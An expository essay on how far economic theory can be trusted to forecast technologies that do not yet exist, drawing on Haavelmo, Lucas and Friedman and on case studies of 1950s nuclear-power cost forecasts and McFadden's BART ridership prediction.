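# How far to trust economic theory about technologies that do not yet exist

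## What it means to use economic theory outside its tested range

Economic theory models how people and firms choose when money, time and materials are scarce, and how their choices add up to prices, wages and output. Economists have compared these models with data, nearly all of it from societies in which human beings did the work, owned the property and bought the goods. A theory's tested range is the set of conditions (prices, institutions, kinds of agent and ways of producing) under which someone has compared it with data. A forecast about a technology that nobody has built yet lies at least partly outside that range. Economists make such forecasts anyway, because people have to make decisions about power stations, railways and research budgets before the data exist.

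Forecasts about familiar things carry a milder form of the same risk, because even a forecaster who stays close to the evidence has to extrapolate. Fradkin (2024), in *Sci-fi economics*, complains that economics has become retrospective, with journals mostly publishing analyses of experiments or policy changes that have already happened. A reader who uses such a study to choose a degree or design a subsidy has to assume that the future will resemble the past in the ways that matter. Fradkin calls this assumption "temporal validity" and says that economists usually leave it unstated. One of the examples is a well-known study of call-centre workers, which found that the less skilled workers gained most from the help of an early language model. Fradkin doubted that anyone could learn much about the wider economy from this, because by 2024 the models were far better, firms seemed likelier to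 automate the calls than to assist the staff, and which workers gain depends on how a firm organises its work.

### The parts of a prediction

Fradkin mentions in passing that autonomous vehicles will change where people live. To turn the remark into a forecast, an economist needs a premise about what the technology can do and what it costs, for example that a car can drive itself from door to door and costs no more than an ordinary one. The economist also needs assumptions about behaviour, with parameters attached. Suppose, using invented figures, that a commuter who drives half an hour each way would pay $20 to avoid an hour at the wheel, but only $10 to avoid an hour as a passenger who can read or sleep. The economist can then deduce the forecast from these assumptions. Driving costs this commuter $20 a day in lost time, and for the same $20 a passenger can ride for an hour each way. So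 some people will move further out, and rents in the centre will fall relative to rents at the edge.

The premise fails if the car costs three times as much as assumed, or works only in dry weather. The economist may still have been right about commuters and rents, and someone who offered only a conditional forecast, of what happens if the premise holds, made no mistake. The behavioural assumptions fail if passengers hate the second half-hour as much as drivers do. Then nobody moves, even though the car arrives as promised. The deduction fails if the economist forgot about traffic. When thousands of people move outward, the roads fill, the hour's ride takes eighty minutes, and the daily cost is about $27 instead of $20. The conclusion is then wrong even though the car works and commuters have the tastes the economist assumed, because it didn't follow from those assumptions. Errors can also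 cancel out, so a forecast that comes true does not show that all its parts were sound.

The economist Robin Hanson published a book that deduces a whole society from the premise that brains can be copied into computers. His colleague Bryan Caplan granted the technology but disputed the rest of the argument. In his review, *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, Caplan calls the reasoning from the premise not very rigorous. On Econlib (2016), he added that standard theory was not enough even to get started, because everything depends on which people get copied and no standard theory covers that. This second objection concerns a missing assumption about behaviour, so better evidence about brain scanning would not answer it.

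### Five departures

What a new technology changes determines how much of the old evidence a forecaster can keep.

| What is new | What the forecaster can keep | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| An option for familiar people | Measured tastes, incomes and habits | Commuters who had only roads get a railway |
| A scale or price | The same people making the same kind of choice, at values outside the data | A central bank sets its interest rate below zero |
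| An institution | The people, though not the rules they are used to | Hospital patients earn tokens for chores and spend them in a ward shop |
| A kind of agent | The logic of choice, if the agent chooses consistently | Software bargains and signs contracts for its owner |
| A way of producing | Bookkeeping identities, and whatever tastes still matter | Factories build more factories without human labour |

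The table does not rank the cases by danger, because a price far outside the data can cause larger errors than a mildly unfamiliar institution. For example, sales records for a good that always cost between $2 and $4 are little help in predicting how much people would use if it were free. A technology can also move from one row to another. Driverless cars would begin as a new option for familiar commuters. If cities then rebuilt themselves around the cars, with different rules for roads, parking and insurance, the early evidence would become outdated even though the people had not changed.

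### Why a relationship that fits can break

An economist can measure a relationship very precisely without knowing when it will stop holding. In the 1940s the Norwegian economist Trygve Haavelmo illustrated this with a car. If a driver records the top speed at each position of the gas pedal on a flat, dry road, the resulting rule is accurate enough for driving at any chosen speed. But the rule doesn't explain how the engine works, and it can fail as soon as some working part changes.

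Haavelmo said that a rule like this has little autonomy, a term he took from Ragnar Frisch. A relation's degree of autonomy is, roughly, the share of an economy's conceivable structures in which the relation would still hold. The laws of friction and heat are highly autonomous with respect to cars, because they describe some parts of the mechanism whatever happens in the others. Haavelmo knew of no formal procedure for finding such relations in an economy. He thought it took factual knowledge and a good deal of judgment.

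A simplified version of one of his examples shows how badly the data can mislead. Suppose that people buy less of a good when its price rises and more when their income rises:

quantity = 10 − 2 × price + 1 × income

Suppose also that income, throughout the years on record, happened to be three times the price. Then every observation fits a simpler formula equally well:

quantity = 10 + 1 × price

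A statistician with only these records would conclude that higher prices raise sales. The simpler formula keeps fitting until something such as a tax raises the price without changing income. Each one-unit price increase then cuts sales by two.

Haavelmo also distinguished the influence a factor could have from the influence it had in a particular set of records. If a factor hardly varied, the data will show almost none of its effect, however powerful it could be. Economists will then drop it from their equations if they find they can do without it. This is a problem for forecasts about a new technology, which may well be the first thing to make such a factor vary substantially.

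Robert Lucas later turned a similar argument against the large forecasting models of the 1970s, and economists now call it the Lucas critique. The standard case is the link between inflation and output. Years of high inflation had also been years of high output, and many economists read this as a trade-off that a government could exploit. Lucas, in *Econometric Policy Evaluation* (1976), showed how the pattern could be real and the policy useless. Suppose that firms produce more than usual only when prices rise faster than they expected:

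output above trend = 0.5 × (inflation − expected inflation)

While inflation fluctuates around 2% and everyone expects 2%, a year of 4% inflation raises output 1% above trend. This trade-off appears in the data year after year. But if the government aims for 4% permanently, people come to expect 4%, the gap between actual and expected inflation falls to zero, and the extra output disappears. The parameters that econometricians had estimated summarized people's decisions, which depended on what people expected of policy, so a new policy changed the parameters.

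Lucas accepted that the models forecast well a few quarters ahead, but denied that this was evidence of anything else. Forecasters largely ignored data from before 1947, refitted their equations often, and shifted an equation's intercept when its recent errors were all in the same direction. Such adjustments keep a model's forecasts close to the facts for a while, even if the economy's underlying structure is drifting. If the parameters change at random from period to period, the error of the next forecast can be small even though a long-run simulation has infinite variance. A good short-range record is therefore very weak evidence of accuracy at long range or under new rules.

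The usual remedy is a structural model, in which economists specify preferences, technology and constraints and derive behaviour from them. When a constraint changes, they can derive the new behaviour instead of assuming the old pattern will continue. In the inflation example, the structural element is a supplier's willingness to produce more when its own price rises relative to other prices. A change in monetary policy should not affect that willingness, although it changes what people expect.

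A structural model can account for a change only in the things its builder allowed to vary. Lucas expected the supply parameter to be stable across economies "at a similar level of development", because it reflects how well goods keep in storage and how readily people will work now instead of later. A footnote adds that technological change also shifts production functions, and that a random walk probably describes those shifts well. So the case for structural models is strongest when the kind of people already studied face a new option, price or institution. A new kind of agent may have different preferences, and a new way of producing replaces the old technology, so the model no longer has the quantities that were supposed to stay fixed.

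There is a gap even for policy. Cooley, LeRoy and Raymon found that the strategy of Lucas and Thomas Sargent is open to Lucas's own objection. In *Counterfactuals, Forecasts, and Choice-Theoretic Modelling of Policy*, Grossman responds by modelling policymakers as people who make choices, like everyone else in the economy.

### Whether false assumptions matter

Structural models rest on assumptions that are plainly untrue of most people and firms, who rarely maximise anything precisely. In *The Methodology of Positive Economics* (1953), Milton Friedman argued that this is no objection, because the goal of a science is to predict things not yet observed, and economists should judge a theory by how well it predicts the class of phenomena it is meant to explain. Critics such as Richard Lester had asked businessmen how they made decisions, and the answers did not match the theory of the firm.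 Friedman thought that questionnaires could suggest new hypotheses but were almost worthless as tests of old ones. He had a point, because every model simplifies, and a list of its unrealistic features does not show which of them will spoil a prediction.

Herbert Simon replied to Friedman in a short 1963 paper, reprinted in Hausman's *Philosophy of Economics Anthology*. Simon split the theory of the firm into three statements: businessmen want to maximise profits; they can and do make the necessary calculations; and market prices and quantities settle where profits are highest. On Friedman's view, the first two may be false as long as the third is true. Simon objected that nobody had observed the third, because an outside tester is no better placed than the firm to find the point of highest profit. There was evidence about the second, and most of it was unfavourable. Simon proposed that if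 real conditions come close enough to a theory's assumptions, its conclusions will be approximately right. A forecaster can therefore check how close the new conditions would come to those assumptions before any results are in.

Paul Samuelson's logical objection, as *Economic Methodology Meets Interpretable Machine Learning* (2020) summarises it, was that if a theory has correct consequences in some limited domain, they support only the part of the theory that consists of those consequences.

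In his 1992 essay *Why Look Under the Hood?*, the philosopher Daniel Hausman argued that the realism of a theory's assumptions matters particularly when economists extend the theory to new circumstances. He compared this to buying a used car. A buyer wants a car that drives safely, cheaply and comfortably, and would have no reason to open the hood if it were possible to test the car over its whole future. But a buyer gets only one test drive, so it makes sense to look at the engine too. It makes sense to examine a theory's assumptions for the same reason, because people want to use the theory in cases where the answer is not yet known.

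Friedman's argument does not justify trusting forecasts about an unbuilt technology. He accepted false assumptions in a theory if it predicted correctly in a stated domain, and nobody has checked any predictions in this domain. Readers can therefore judge such forecasts only by how realistic their assumptions are, a test Friedman wanted to set aside.

Gilboa, Postlewaite and colleagues (2018), in *Economics: Between Prediction and Criticism*, describe a more modest use of theory than prediction, which is to criticise arguments. In their example, a government raises the tax on a good and uses current sales to estimate the revenue. An economist may be unable to predict the revenue but can still point out that people will probably buy a different amount once the tax is in place. Economists can usually model a situation in several reasonable ways. Gilboa and colleagues say that a theory predicts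 an outcome if the outcome follows in all of these models, and that it serves to criticise an argument if the argument's conclusion does not follow in at least one of them.

They apply this to the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts the split or rejects it, leaving both with nothing. If the players care only about money, the first offers very little and the second accepts. If they also care about pride or fairness, the second may reject a low offer. Game theory alone can't show which model is right, but it does show that a confident forecast of low offers depends on assuming that players care only about money.

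Criticism of this kind is more reliable outside the theory's tested range than prediction is. Many economic results hold only with other things equal, which they never are. This makes the results hard to test, but economists can still use them to expose a bad argument. The economist who brings up traffic in the driverless-car example need not know how many people will move. But a sound criticism may concern a tiny effect. Gilboa and colleagues also rely on common sense to decide which models are reasonable, and there is little basis for that judgment when nobody has seen the technology. If almost any model counts as reasonable, nearly every argument is open to criticism and no conclusion holds in all of them.

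### Positions on forecasting new technologies

Hanson holds that standard theory applies to an assumed technology much as it does to an existing one. Wescott reports in a Chronicle of Higher Education profile that Hanson thinks research on the past has reached diminishing returns compared with research on the future, and that admitting only well-supported ideas throws away useful thinking. Fradkin also wants economists to model industries and policies that do not exist yet, mostly with the tools they already have. For instance, a model of electric-car adoption could compare refunds for buyers with more charging stations or subsidies for producers. Fradkin says such modelling would be hard and full of judgement calls, but more useful than many studies of the past. Fradkin disagrees with Daron Acemoglu's estimate of AI's effect on productivity but praises the work because Acemoglu states his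 assumptions, so others can challenge them, and gives a number that someone can later check.

The opposite view is that theory stops being reliable once a technology changes society itself. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that many people in technology had told him that one can foresee inventions but not their social consequences. A narrower version is that we can make forecasts about worlds like ours but not about creatures much smarter than we are. The podcast host Nikola Danaylov objected instead that no social science could justify arrangements that are fundamentally ethical and political. Hanson, in *Is Social Science Extremist?*, took this as a denial that anyone can predict social outcomes better than chance, and suspected that Danaylov mainly disliked the outcomes. That reading seems uncharitable, because Danaylov was asking for a justification, which a forecast neither provides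 nor needs. The stronger case against Hanson comes from Haavelmo and Lucas, and depends on whether particular economic relations would survive a particular change.

Others would rather trust historical trends. They can argue that a growth rate that held roughly steady through electrification and the spread of computers has outlasted several upheavals, unlike a deduction from first principles. The usual reply, which Hanson presents as the conventional wisdom in a passage quoted on Econlib, is that disruptive technologies change the trends. Haavelmo's warning applies to trends too, since a trend may have lasted only because the changes that would break it never happened. The choice between a trend and a model then depends on whether the new technology resembles the ones that the trend survived.

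A fourth group would explore several scenarios without assigning them probabilities. If small events decide which path history takes, a model can describe a possible path without forecasting the actual one. A reply to Hanson in Washington Monthly comes close to this view. It argues that social scientists should identify the forces that limit the range of possible futures and give up on specific predictions. It mainly disputes the idea that competition will reliably find the most efficient arrangement. It accepts that firms in existing markets come to resemble one another to some extent, but argues that imitation among similar people, together with politics, may explain this at least as well as efficiency does. Scenarios suit this doubt about where competition leads, but someone who has to decide whether to build the railway must still treat some scenarios as more likely than others.

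## Nuclear power: what economists predicted in 1950 and what it cost

In 1946, before any utility sold electricity from a nuclear reactor, a group of economists and engineers set out to predict how it would affect the economy. The Social Science Research Council started the project, and Jacob Marschak and Sam Schurr directed it for the Cowles Commission, an institute in Chicago that specialised in mathematical economics. Haavelmo was on the Commission's staff in the same period, and his colleagues shared his view of why forecasters need theory. *History of the Cowles Commission, 1932–1952* (2009) mentions atomic energy, nylon and new taxes as changes whose effects economists may have to predict without direct experience.

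The Commission soon had evidence of how hard prediction was, even for the same country a few years later and with no new source of energy. Lawrence Klein had fitted a fifteen-equation model of the American economy to data from 1921 to 1941. Three equations were definitions, which no data could contradict. When Andrew Marshall compared the other twelve with data from 1945 and 1946, seven still held, two were doubtful and the data clearly contradicted three.

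### Industry by industry

*Economic Aspects of Atomic Power* (Marschak and Schurr, 1950) compares the costs of atomic and conventional power, then examines a series of industries one at a time, and finally whole economies, including poor countries that hoped to industrialise. An earlier paper, *Economic Aspects of Atomic Energy as a Source of Power* (1947), had already treated the cost of atomic energy and the effects of using it as separate questions. It treats electricity as the most likely first use, though factories and homes could in principle take heat straight from a reactor.

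The industries included aluminium, chlorine and caustic soda, phosphate fertiliser, cement, brick, flat glass, iron and steel, railways and home heating. For each, the economists compared the cost of energy with the total cost of production, because energy's share of the total limits how much cheaper energy can save. In a hypothetical example, if electricity makes up 20% of an aluminium smelter's costs and its price halves, aluminium becomes 10% cheaper to make. A brickworks that spends 2% of its budget on electricity saves only 1%. A railway that runs on coal saves nothing until it has bought electric locomotives and put up wires, which can cost more than it would save.

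Location also mattered, because a reactor needs so little fuel by weight that a smelter supplied by one need not stand near a coalfield or a waterfall. According to a summary for businessmen, *Atomic Power in Selected Industries* (1949), the Cowles economists expected capital charges (the yearly interest and depreciation on a plant) to matter much more to the cost of atomic power than uranium or thorium. They also expected the cost to stay stable over a plant's life. The two expectations are consistent, because a utility that has already paid for its reactor has few remaining costs besides the interest.

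Herbert Simon, whose later reply to Friedman came up in the previous section, took charge of the macroeconomic part. Simon, in *Herbert Simon*, an autobiographical sketch for the Nobel Foundation, recalled using two tools. One was activity analysis, which Tjalling Koopmans was then developing at the Commission. It lists the available methods of production, each with its own recipe of inputs, and finds the most efficient mix. The other was the Cobb-Douglas function, an older formula for output. With electricity at 2% of cost it looks like this:

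output = constant × electricity^0.02 × other inputs^0.98

In a competitive economy the exponents equal the inputs' shares of total cost. An economist can therefore use this formula to calculate the value of cheaper electricity while knowing very little about what people do with it.

### The cost-share rule

The same result holds more generally, as long as the change is small. Suppose an economy produces $1,000 of goods a year and $20 of the cost is electricity. Engineers find a way to generate electricity with half the labour and equipment.

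The old quantity of electricity now costs $10, so labour and equipment worth $10 have nothing to do. In a competitive economy, their pay matched what they could have produced elsewhere. Once they move to other work, they turn out about $10 of other goods. Output has risen by $10 in $1,000, or 1%, which is electricity's 2% share multiplied by the 50% saving:

rise in output ≈ input's share of total cost × fall in the input's cost

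Cheaper electricity also leads people to use more of it. If the price cut is small, the extra use adds almost no benefit, because firms were already buying electricity up to the point where spending another dollar on it gained them only a dollar.

Charles Hulten proved a general version of this rule in 1978, now called Hulten's theorem, and Daron Acemoglu has since applied it to AI. Hulten measured an input's share as total sales of the input divided by national output. For electricity, total sales include what steelmakers use, which consumers pay for when they buy cars. The rule is useful for forecasting the effects of a technology that has not been built, because the share is available from existing statistics. However, it assumes that markets are competitive and that labour and equipment no longer needed are used elsewhere.

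### Where the rule breaks down

A halving is already a large change, and the answer starts to depend on how easily electricity can replace other inputs. Economists measure this by the elasticity of substitution. At zero, producers need electricity and everything else in fixed proportions. At one, the Cobb-Douglas formula applies and electricity's share of spending stays constant whatever its price. At two, people switch to electricity so readily that its share grows as it gets cheaper. Starting from a 2% share, the standard formula gives these increases in output:

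| Elasticity of substitution | Electricity's price halves | Its price falls to a hundredth |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 1 | 1.4% | 9.6% |
| 2 | 2.0% | 198% |

A forecaster who picks the wrong row is off by at most one percentage point if the price of electricity halves, but if it falls to a hundredth, the predicted effect ranges from a minor convenience to a tripling of national output. Electricity's existing share of cost is 2% in all six cases, so it can't help the forecaster choose a row. Data from years when the price moved by a few per cent won't help much either, for the reason Haavelmo gave about factors that hardly vary.

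The rule can also fail badly in the other direction, by underestimating the losses from shortages. If electricity has no substitute and half of it disappears, half of all production stops, but the rule predicts a loss of about 1%. In a 2019 paper, David Baqaee and Emmanuel Farhi worked out the terms that the rule leaves out. When inputs are hard to replace, losses are larger and gains are smaller than the rule implies. They pointed out that the rule treats a shock to electricity generation like a shock to a large retailer with the same sales, even though shoppers can go to another shop.

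New uses are a bigger difficulty for long-range forecasts, because an input's share of cost reflects only its existing uses. Electric motors saved factories some coal, but they also let owners give each machine its own motor and rearrange the building around the work. In *Population in Relation to Nuclear Energy Potentials*, a paper for a United Nations conference in 1954, Isard and Whitney admitted that they could not know which new processes and products might come out of nuclear research. They drew a comparison with the motor car, whose largest effects nobody had planned. They conceded this even though both were sceptical of the optimism about reactors and Walter Isard was a critic of the Cowles method.

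Anyone who thought the cost-share view too modest could also cite the historical growth in income and energy use. Tybout (1957) reported in *Atomic Power and Energy Resource Planning* that real national income in the United States rose 3.83 times between 1900 and 1950 while energy consumption rose 3.48 times. Equipment also became about 2.7 times as efficient at turning fuel into useful energy, so useful energy grew roughly ninefold. This correlation doesn't show that cheap energy makes countries proportionally richer. People with higher incomes also heat more rooms and drive further, and the correlation would look much the same if income were driving energy use. The figures show that 2% underestimates what an economy would lose without energy, but they are little help in estimating the gain from replacing one source of heat for making steam with another at about the same price.

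### What forecasters expected reactors to cost

The earliest estimates were fairly sober. In 1946 a group of scientists told Bernard Baruch, the American representative on the United Nations Atomic Energy Commission, that atomic power would cost 23% more than coal power at East Coast coal prices. TIME reported their estimate that a 75,000-kilowatt plant would cost $25 million, or about $333 a kilowatt.

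By 1954 Francis McCune of General Electric had estimated that electricity from a reactor would cost slightly less than electricity from coal. His comparison, which Isard and Whitney reprinted, assumed two plants of 300,000 kilowatts, each running at 80% of capacity.

| | Boiling-water reactor | Coal plant |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Investment per kilowatt | $243 | $160 |
| Fixed charges, mills per kilowatt-hour | 4.65 | 3.0 |
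| Operation | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Fuel | 1.35 | 3.4 |
| Total | 6.7 | 6.9 |

The reactor's cost advantage is 0.2 mills per kilowatt-hour, and its fixed charges are 4.65 mills. The advantage would disappear if the reactor cost just over 4% more to build than McCune assumed. It would also disappear if the interest rate rose by two percentage points, because the reactor requires $83 more capital per kilowatt.

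Isard and Whitney disputed the assumption that a reactor would run at 80% of capacity. American steam plants typically ran at about half their capacity, and households in particular use power unevenly through the day. They estimated that at 50% the reactor's electricity would cost 11 to 12 mills. That seems too high, since spreading McCune's fixed charges over fewer hours gives about 9.5, but the same calculation gives 8.7 for coal, so coal is still cheaper. They thought reactors would be even less economical in a poor country, where capital was expensive and there were too few motors and appliances to use a large reactor's output. They concluded that atomic power was unlikely to do much by 1975 to support growing populations at rising standards of living.

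In the same year Lewis Strauss, chairman of the US Atomic Energy Commission, said that the next generation would have electricity "too cheap to meter". According to Invention & Technology's *Nuclear Power*, the phrase meant that customers would pay a low fixed monthly fee and use as much as they liked. That would make sense for a plant with almost no fuel cost, but the fee would still have to cover the plant, the wires and the staff. Makhijani calculates that even with free fuel, electricity for homes and small businesses would have cost 85% as much, and adds that several government and corporate studies before 1954 had found no prospect of cheap nuclear power. A nuclear advocate writing in Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance* argues that the technologists had promised only to compete with coal. The estimates of 1946 and 1954 support this, so Strauss's remark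 seems a poor guide to what experts believed.

The costly mistakes came later, when utilities started buying. Between late 1962 and mid-1966, manufacturers sold 13 plants at fixed "turnkey" prices. In 1966 the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power producer, ordered a reactor close to Alabama's coalfields. Many people took this as proof that nuclear power had arrived. Utilities ordered 72 reactors between 1963 and 1969. Forecasts from those years and later compare with subsequent costs as follows, in constant 1979 dollars:

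| Estimate | Capital cost per kilowatt | Generating cost, mills per kilowatt-hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Forecasts of 1963–68 | $290 | 9 |
| Forecasts of 1969–72 | $370 | 11 |
| Forecasts of 1973–74 | $680 | 21 |
| Plants due in the mid-1980s | $2,225 | 61 |

The last row gives mid-1980s estimates for plants about to open, some of them unfinished. Nobody in 1965 was forecasting the cost of those particular plants, so comparing $290 with $2,225 exaggerates the typical error. For non-turnkey plants ordered from 1963 to 1974, buyers expected about $350 a kilowatt on average, and the final figure was around $1,280, more than three and a half times the forecast. That figure includes projections for 34 plants under construction. The overruns also grew. Plants ordered in 1965 cost about twice the original estimate and those ordered in 1968 about three times, though these two ratios include general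 inflation.

Costs have stayed high since. The two reactors that Georgia Power and its partners completed in 2023 and 2024 cost over $30 billion for about 2,200 megawatts, or more than $13,000 a kilowatt in current dollars. Nuclear plants now supply about 9% of the world's electricity and only about 5% of China's, according to Origins' *The Unkept Promise of Nuclear Power*.

### Why the forecasts were too low

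Forecasters relied heavily on learning curves. In many industries, costs fall by a steady percentage each time the total number of units built doubles. If the percentage is 20, the eighth unit costs about half as much as the first. As early as the mid-1950s, forecasters assumed that learning and larger plants would halve the cost of reactors, and they took this reduction from estimates that were already optimistic. Learning curves work when a factory makes the same thing repeatedly, but reactor builders kept changing the design, so experience on one plant carried over only partly to the next. Workers did learn in the 1970s, but new technical problems added more to costs than this learning saved.

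The plants also grew about fivefold during the 1960s, before anyone had run the large ones for long. Up to 1970, complete cost records existed for only five plants above 500 megawatts. By 1962, analysts at the RAND Corporation had found that cost overruns grow with the size of the technological leap, so people had reason to expect overruns even without knowing about reactors. *Nuclear Reactions*, an article published in Resources at the time, described the industry's advance as resting on "the calculated expectation, not the accomplished demonstration, of competitiveness".

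Real costs rose mainly because safety standards tightened. Cost studies assumed a fixed design, but regulators kept adding requirements, some of which meant rebuilding parts of half-finished plants. In 1967 the Atomic Energy Commission expected construction to take 48 months, and in 1974 it expected 60. Plants completed between 1971 and 1978 took 78 months on average, and the owners paid interest throughout construction.

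Forecasters had assumed that finished reactors would run at 75% to 80% of capacity, but through mid-1980 plants above 800 megawatts averaged 54% and those between 400 and 800 megawatts averaged 66%. Because fixed costs were about four-fifths of the total, this error alone made expected generating costs about 20% too low. Isard and Whitney had rightly doubted the capacity assumption, but they expected weak demand to keep reactors idle, and the actual reasons were mostly technical.

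Most of the forecasts came from people who wanted reactors built. The manufacturers were competing for orders, and the Atomic Energy Commission had to promote the technology as well as regulate it. Utilities had less reason to check the figures closely because they expected to pass overruns on to customers. Later estimates suggest that the manufacturers subsidised the 13 turnkey plants by about half to create a market, so the prices of those plants were poor evidence of cost, although economists usually treat selling prices as good evidence. Much of the correction came from outsiders such as Charles Komanoff, an analyst who worked for state governments and anti-nuclear groups. Komanoff's clients had an interest too, but in 1984 Congress's Office of Technology Assessment found his projections more credible than the Department of Energy's.

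Young (1998), in *Atomic Energy Costing*, puts much of the blame on scientists and engineers who treated cost as a technical problem and neglected the interest rate. His example is John Cockcroft, the physicist who led Britain's atomic research. In a discussion about expensive hand-made bricks for a Cambridge college, the economist Frank Hahn tried to explain to Cockcroft how interest rates bear on how durable a building should be. Cockcroft smiled and ordered more bricks. Interest matters a great deal for reactors, but a forecaster who used the right rate and McCune's $243 would still have missed most of the overrun.

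### Which part of the reasoning failed

The engineering premise was wrong by a wide margin. The economists' main deduction was that a cheaper source of electricity would raise national output by roughly its saving multiplied by electricity's share of cost. This cost-share rule was never properly tested, because reactors did not make electricity much cheaper. The small effect of nuclear power on national income therefore does not count as a success for the rule, since a theory that predicted enormous gains from very cheap electricity would fit the same history.

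The deduction still depended less on the engineers being right than the investment decisions did. At a 2% share, a reactor that makes electricity 20% cheaper adds about 0.4% to output. If it turns out 20% more expensive, utilities can go on burning coal and output hardly changes. An economist who predicted a small effect would have been right in both cases. But an error of 5% could lead a utility to choose the wrong plant of the two in McCune's table. Such a buyer could learn from the Cowles economists' point about capital charges that it should investigate the cost of construction, but not what that cost would be.

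Isard and Whitney's forecast for 1975 came true, but it was easier to get right than it looks. They argued that reactors would do little for poor countries even at General Electric's optimistic prices. The real prices were much higher, which further limited what reactors did for those countries. The forecast's success is therefore little evidence of how accurate they were about capital markets or the demand for power there.

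One large error was economic. Marvel and May point out in *Game Changers for Nuclear Energy* that the US Energy Information Administration expected the country to have 1,200 gigawatts of nuclear capacity by 2000, and it had 98. Part of the gap arose because long-range models of the early 1970s extended the trend from years of cheap oil and badly overestimated how much energy Americans would use in 2000. When oil prices jumped, people insulated their houses and bought more efficient machines. Basic economic theory predicts that people will use less energy when its price rises, so the modellers would have done better with more theory. Only one of the early forecasts that Marvel and May review came close to actual consumption. Its author, Amory Lovins, wanted to show that a future powered by renewable energy was possible and had not tried to project current trends.

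## San Francisco's BART railway: forecasting demand for a service nobody had used

Reactors never made electricity much cheaper, so nobody learned whether economists were right about the effects of cheaper electricity. The Bay Area Rapid Transit system (BART), a new railway around San Francisco Bay, gave them a fairer test because it opened and researchers could count its riders. It carried its first passengers in 1972 and began running trains under the bay in 1974. Daniel McFadden, an economist at Berkeley, saw it as a chance to test a theory of choice on a service that local commuters had never used.

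One way to forecast demand for a new service is to ask people whether they would use it, but Adams notes in *Estimating Demand* that people find it hard to predict their own use of something new. Transport planners in 1970 mostly relied on the gravity model, which McFadden (2002) describes in *The Path to Discrete-Choice Models*. They divided a city into zones and assumed that travel between two zones rose with the number of people or jobs in them and fell with travel time. The model could account for a wider freeway, which shortens certain trips, but was little help with a new kind of transport. It also averaged away facts about individuals, such as whether someone had a car available for the trip. McFadden, whose team's motto was "Zones don't travel; people travel," proposed to model each traveller's choice instead.

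### From tastes to shares

McFadden assumed that each commuter picks the option with the highest utility, a number that stands for how much the commuter likes it. The utility has two parts:

utility = part the economist can calculate + part the economist cannot see

The first part depends on things such as time and cost. The second covers circumstances that appear in no survey, for example a bad knee or a brother-in-law who drives the same way. Individuals in this theory do not choose at random. As the Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences explains in *The Scientific Contributions of James Heckman and Daniel McFadden* (2000), chance comes in only because the economist lacks information about them. If the unseen parts are independent of one another and follow a particular bell-like curve (the extreme-value distribution), the share of people who choose option i has a simple form, called the logit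 formula:

share of i = exp(vᵢ) / [exp(v₁) + exp(v₂) + … + exp(vₙ)]

Here v is the part the economist can calculate, and exp(v) is 2.718 raised to the power v.

Suppose that a survey of people who go to work by car or bus yields these weights for a round trip (the figures are invented):

v = −0.05 × minutes − 0.4 × dollars

These commuters would pay $1 to save eight minutes. Their city now plans a train that takes 50 minutes and costs $4.

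| | Minutes | Dollars | v | exp(v) | Share without the train | Share with the train |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Car | 40 | 5 | −4.0 | 0.0183 | 57% | 38% |
| Bus | 70 | 2 | −4.3 | 0.0136 | 43% | 28% |
| Train | 50 | 4 | −4.1 | 0.0166 | – | 34% |

Nobody in the survey had used the new railway, but their existing travel choices showed how they traded time against money. That is enough to forecast demand if time and money are all that matter to travellers. The weights people put on each describe their tastes, which a new railway should not alter, so the method also meets Lucas's requirement that a model's parameters stay the same after the change being studied.

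Economists also add a constant to each option's v to represent the average effect of everything they left out, such as comfort or the fear of crime. They can estimate the constants for cars and buses from past choices, but they have to guess the one for the train. The table uses zero for the train, which gives it a 34% share. With a constant of −1, its share would be 16%.

The formula also has a well-known weakness. It makes the ratio of two options' shares depend only on those two options, so car commuters in the table outnumber bus commuters by 1.35 to 1 both before and after the train arrives. Economists call this property independence of irrelevant alternatives, and forecasts that rely on it can be wrong. Suppose half of a town's commuters drive and half take a red bus, and the bus company then paints half of its buses blue. If nobody cares about the colour, half the commuters should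 still drive and a quarter should take each kind of bus. But a forecaster who enters the blue bus as a third option with the same v will predict a third for each, and so wrongly forecast that the share who drive will fall from half to a third.

Gerard Debreu pointed out this problem in 1960. One remedy, which McFadden helped to develop, is the nested logit model. In it, people might first choose between driving and public transport, and then among the kinds of public transport, so a blue bus takes its passengers mainly from the red one. The simple formula survived partly because the property that causes the problem also lets a forecaster add a new option without estimating anything again.

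### The published result

McFadden's team surveyed travellers in 1972, carried out a larger survey in 1973 and interviewed the same people again in 1975, when BART was running. McFadden gives this comparison for journeys to work:

| | Predicted share | Actual share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| BART | 6.3% | 6.2% |
| Bus | 14.9% | 12.2% |
| Carpool | 22.9% | 21.7% |
| Driving alone | 55.8% | 59.9% |

The official forecast for BART was about 15%. According to McFadden, it was based very loosely on gravity-model calculations, with some boosterism mixed in. Econlib presents the 15% and the 6.3% from choice theory as rival predictions. On that reading, choice theory missed by a tenth of a percentage point.

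### Where the 6.3% came from

The team estimated its weights from choices people made before BART opened, but it calculated the 6.3% afterwards. Kenneth Train, also at Berkeley, gives the details in a conference paper, *A Summary of the Results of a Validation Test* (1977). He fitted a logit model to 771 workers who had driven alone, shared a car, walked to a bus or driven to a bus. He then applied the model to a sample of about 635 workers taken after the opening, treating BART as three separate options depending on how a rider reached the station.

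| | Predicted share | Actual share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Driving alone | 53.2% | 59.5% |
| Carpool | 21.0% | 21.6% |
| Bus, reached on foot | 11.4% | 10.7% |
| Bus, reached by car | 2.2% | 1.4% |
| BART, reached on foot | 7.5% | 0.6% |
| BART, reached by bus | 0.8% | 0.9% |
| BART, reached by car | 3.9% | 5.2% |

The predictions in the three BART rows add up to 12.3%, but the actual share was 6.8%. The error comes from overestimating how many people would walk to the station. The model implied about 48 in the sample, and there were four.

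Train then dropped those four people from the sample, removed walking to BART from everyone else's options and recalculated the shares. The model now predicted 55.8% for driving alone (the actual share in the reduced sample was 59.9%), 22.9% for carpools (actual 21.7%), 14.9% for the two kinds of bus trip combined (actual 12.2%) and 6.3% for the two remaining kinds of BART trip (actual 6.2%). These are the eight figures in McFadden's table. The famous 6.3% is therefore a prediction of BART's share assuming that nobody walked to it, and Train added that assumption only after the data had shown that hardly anyone did.

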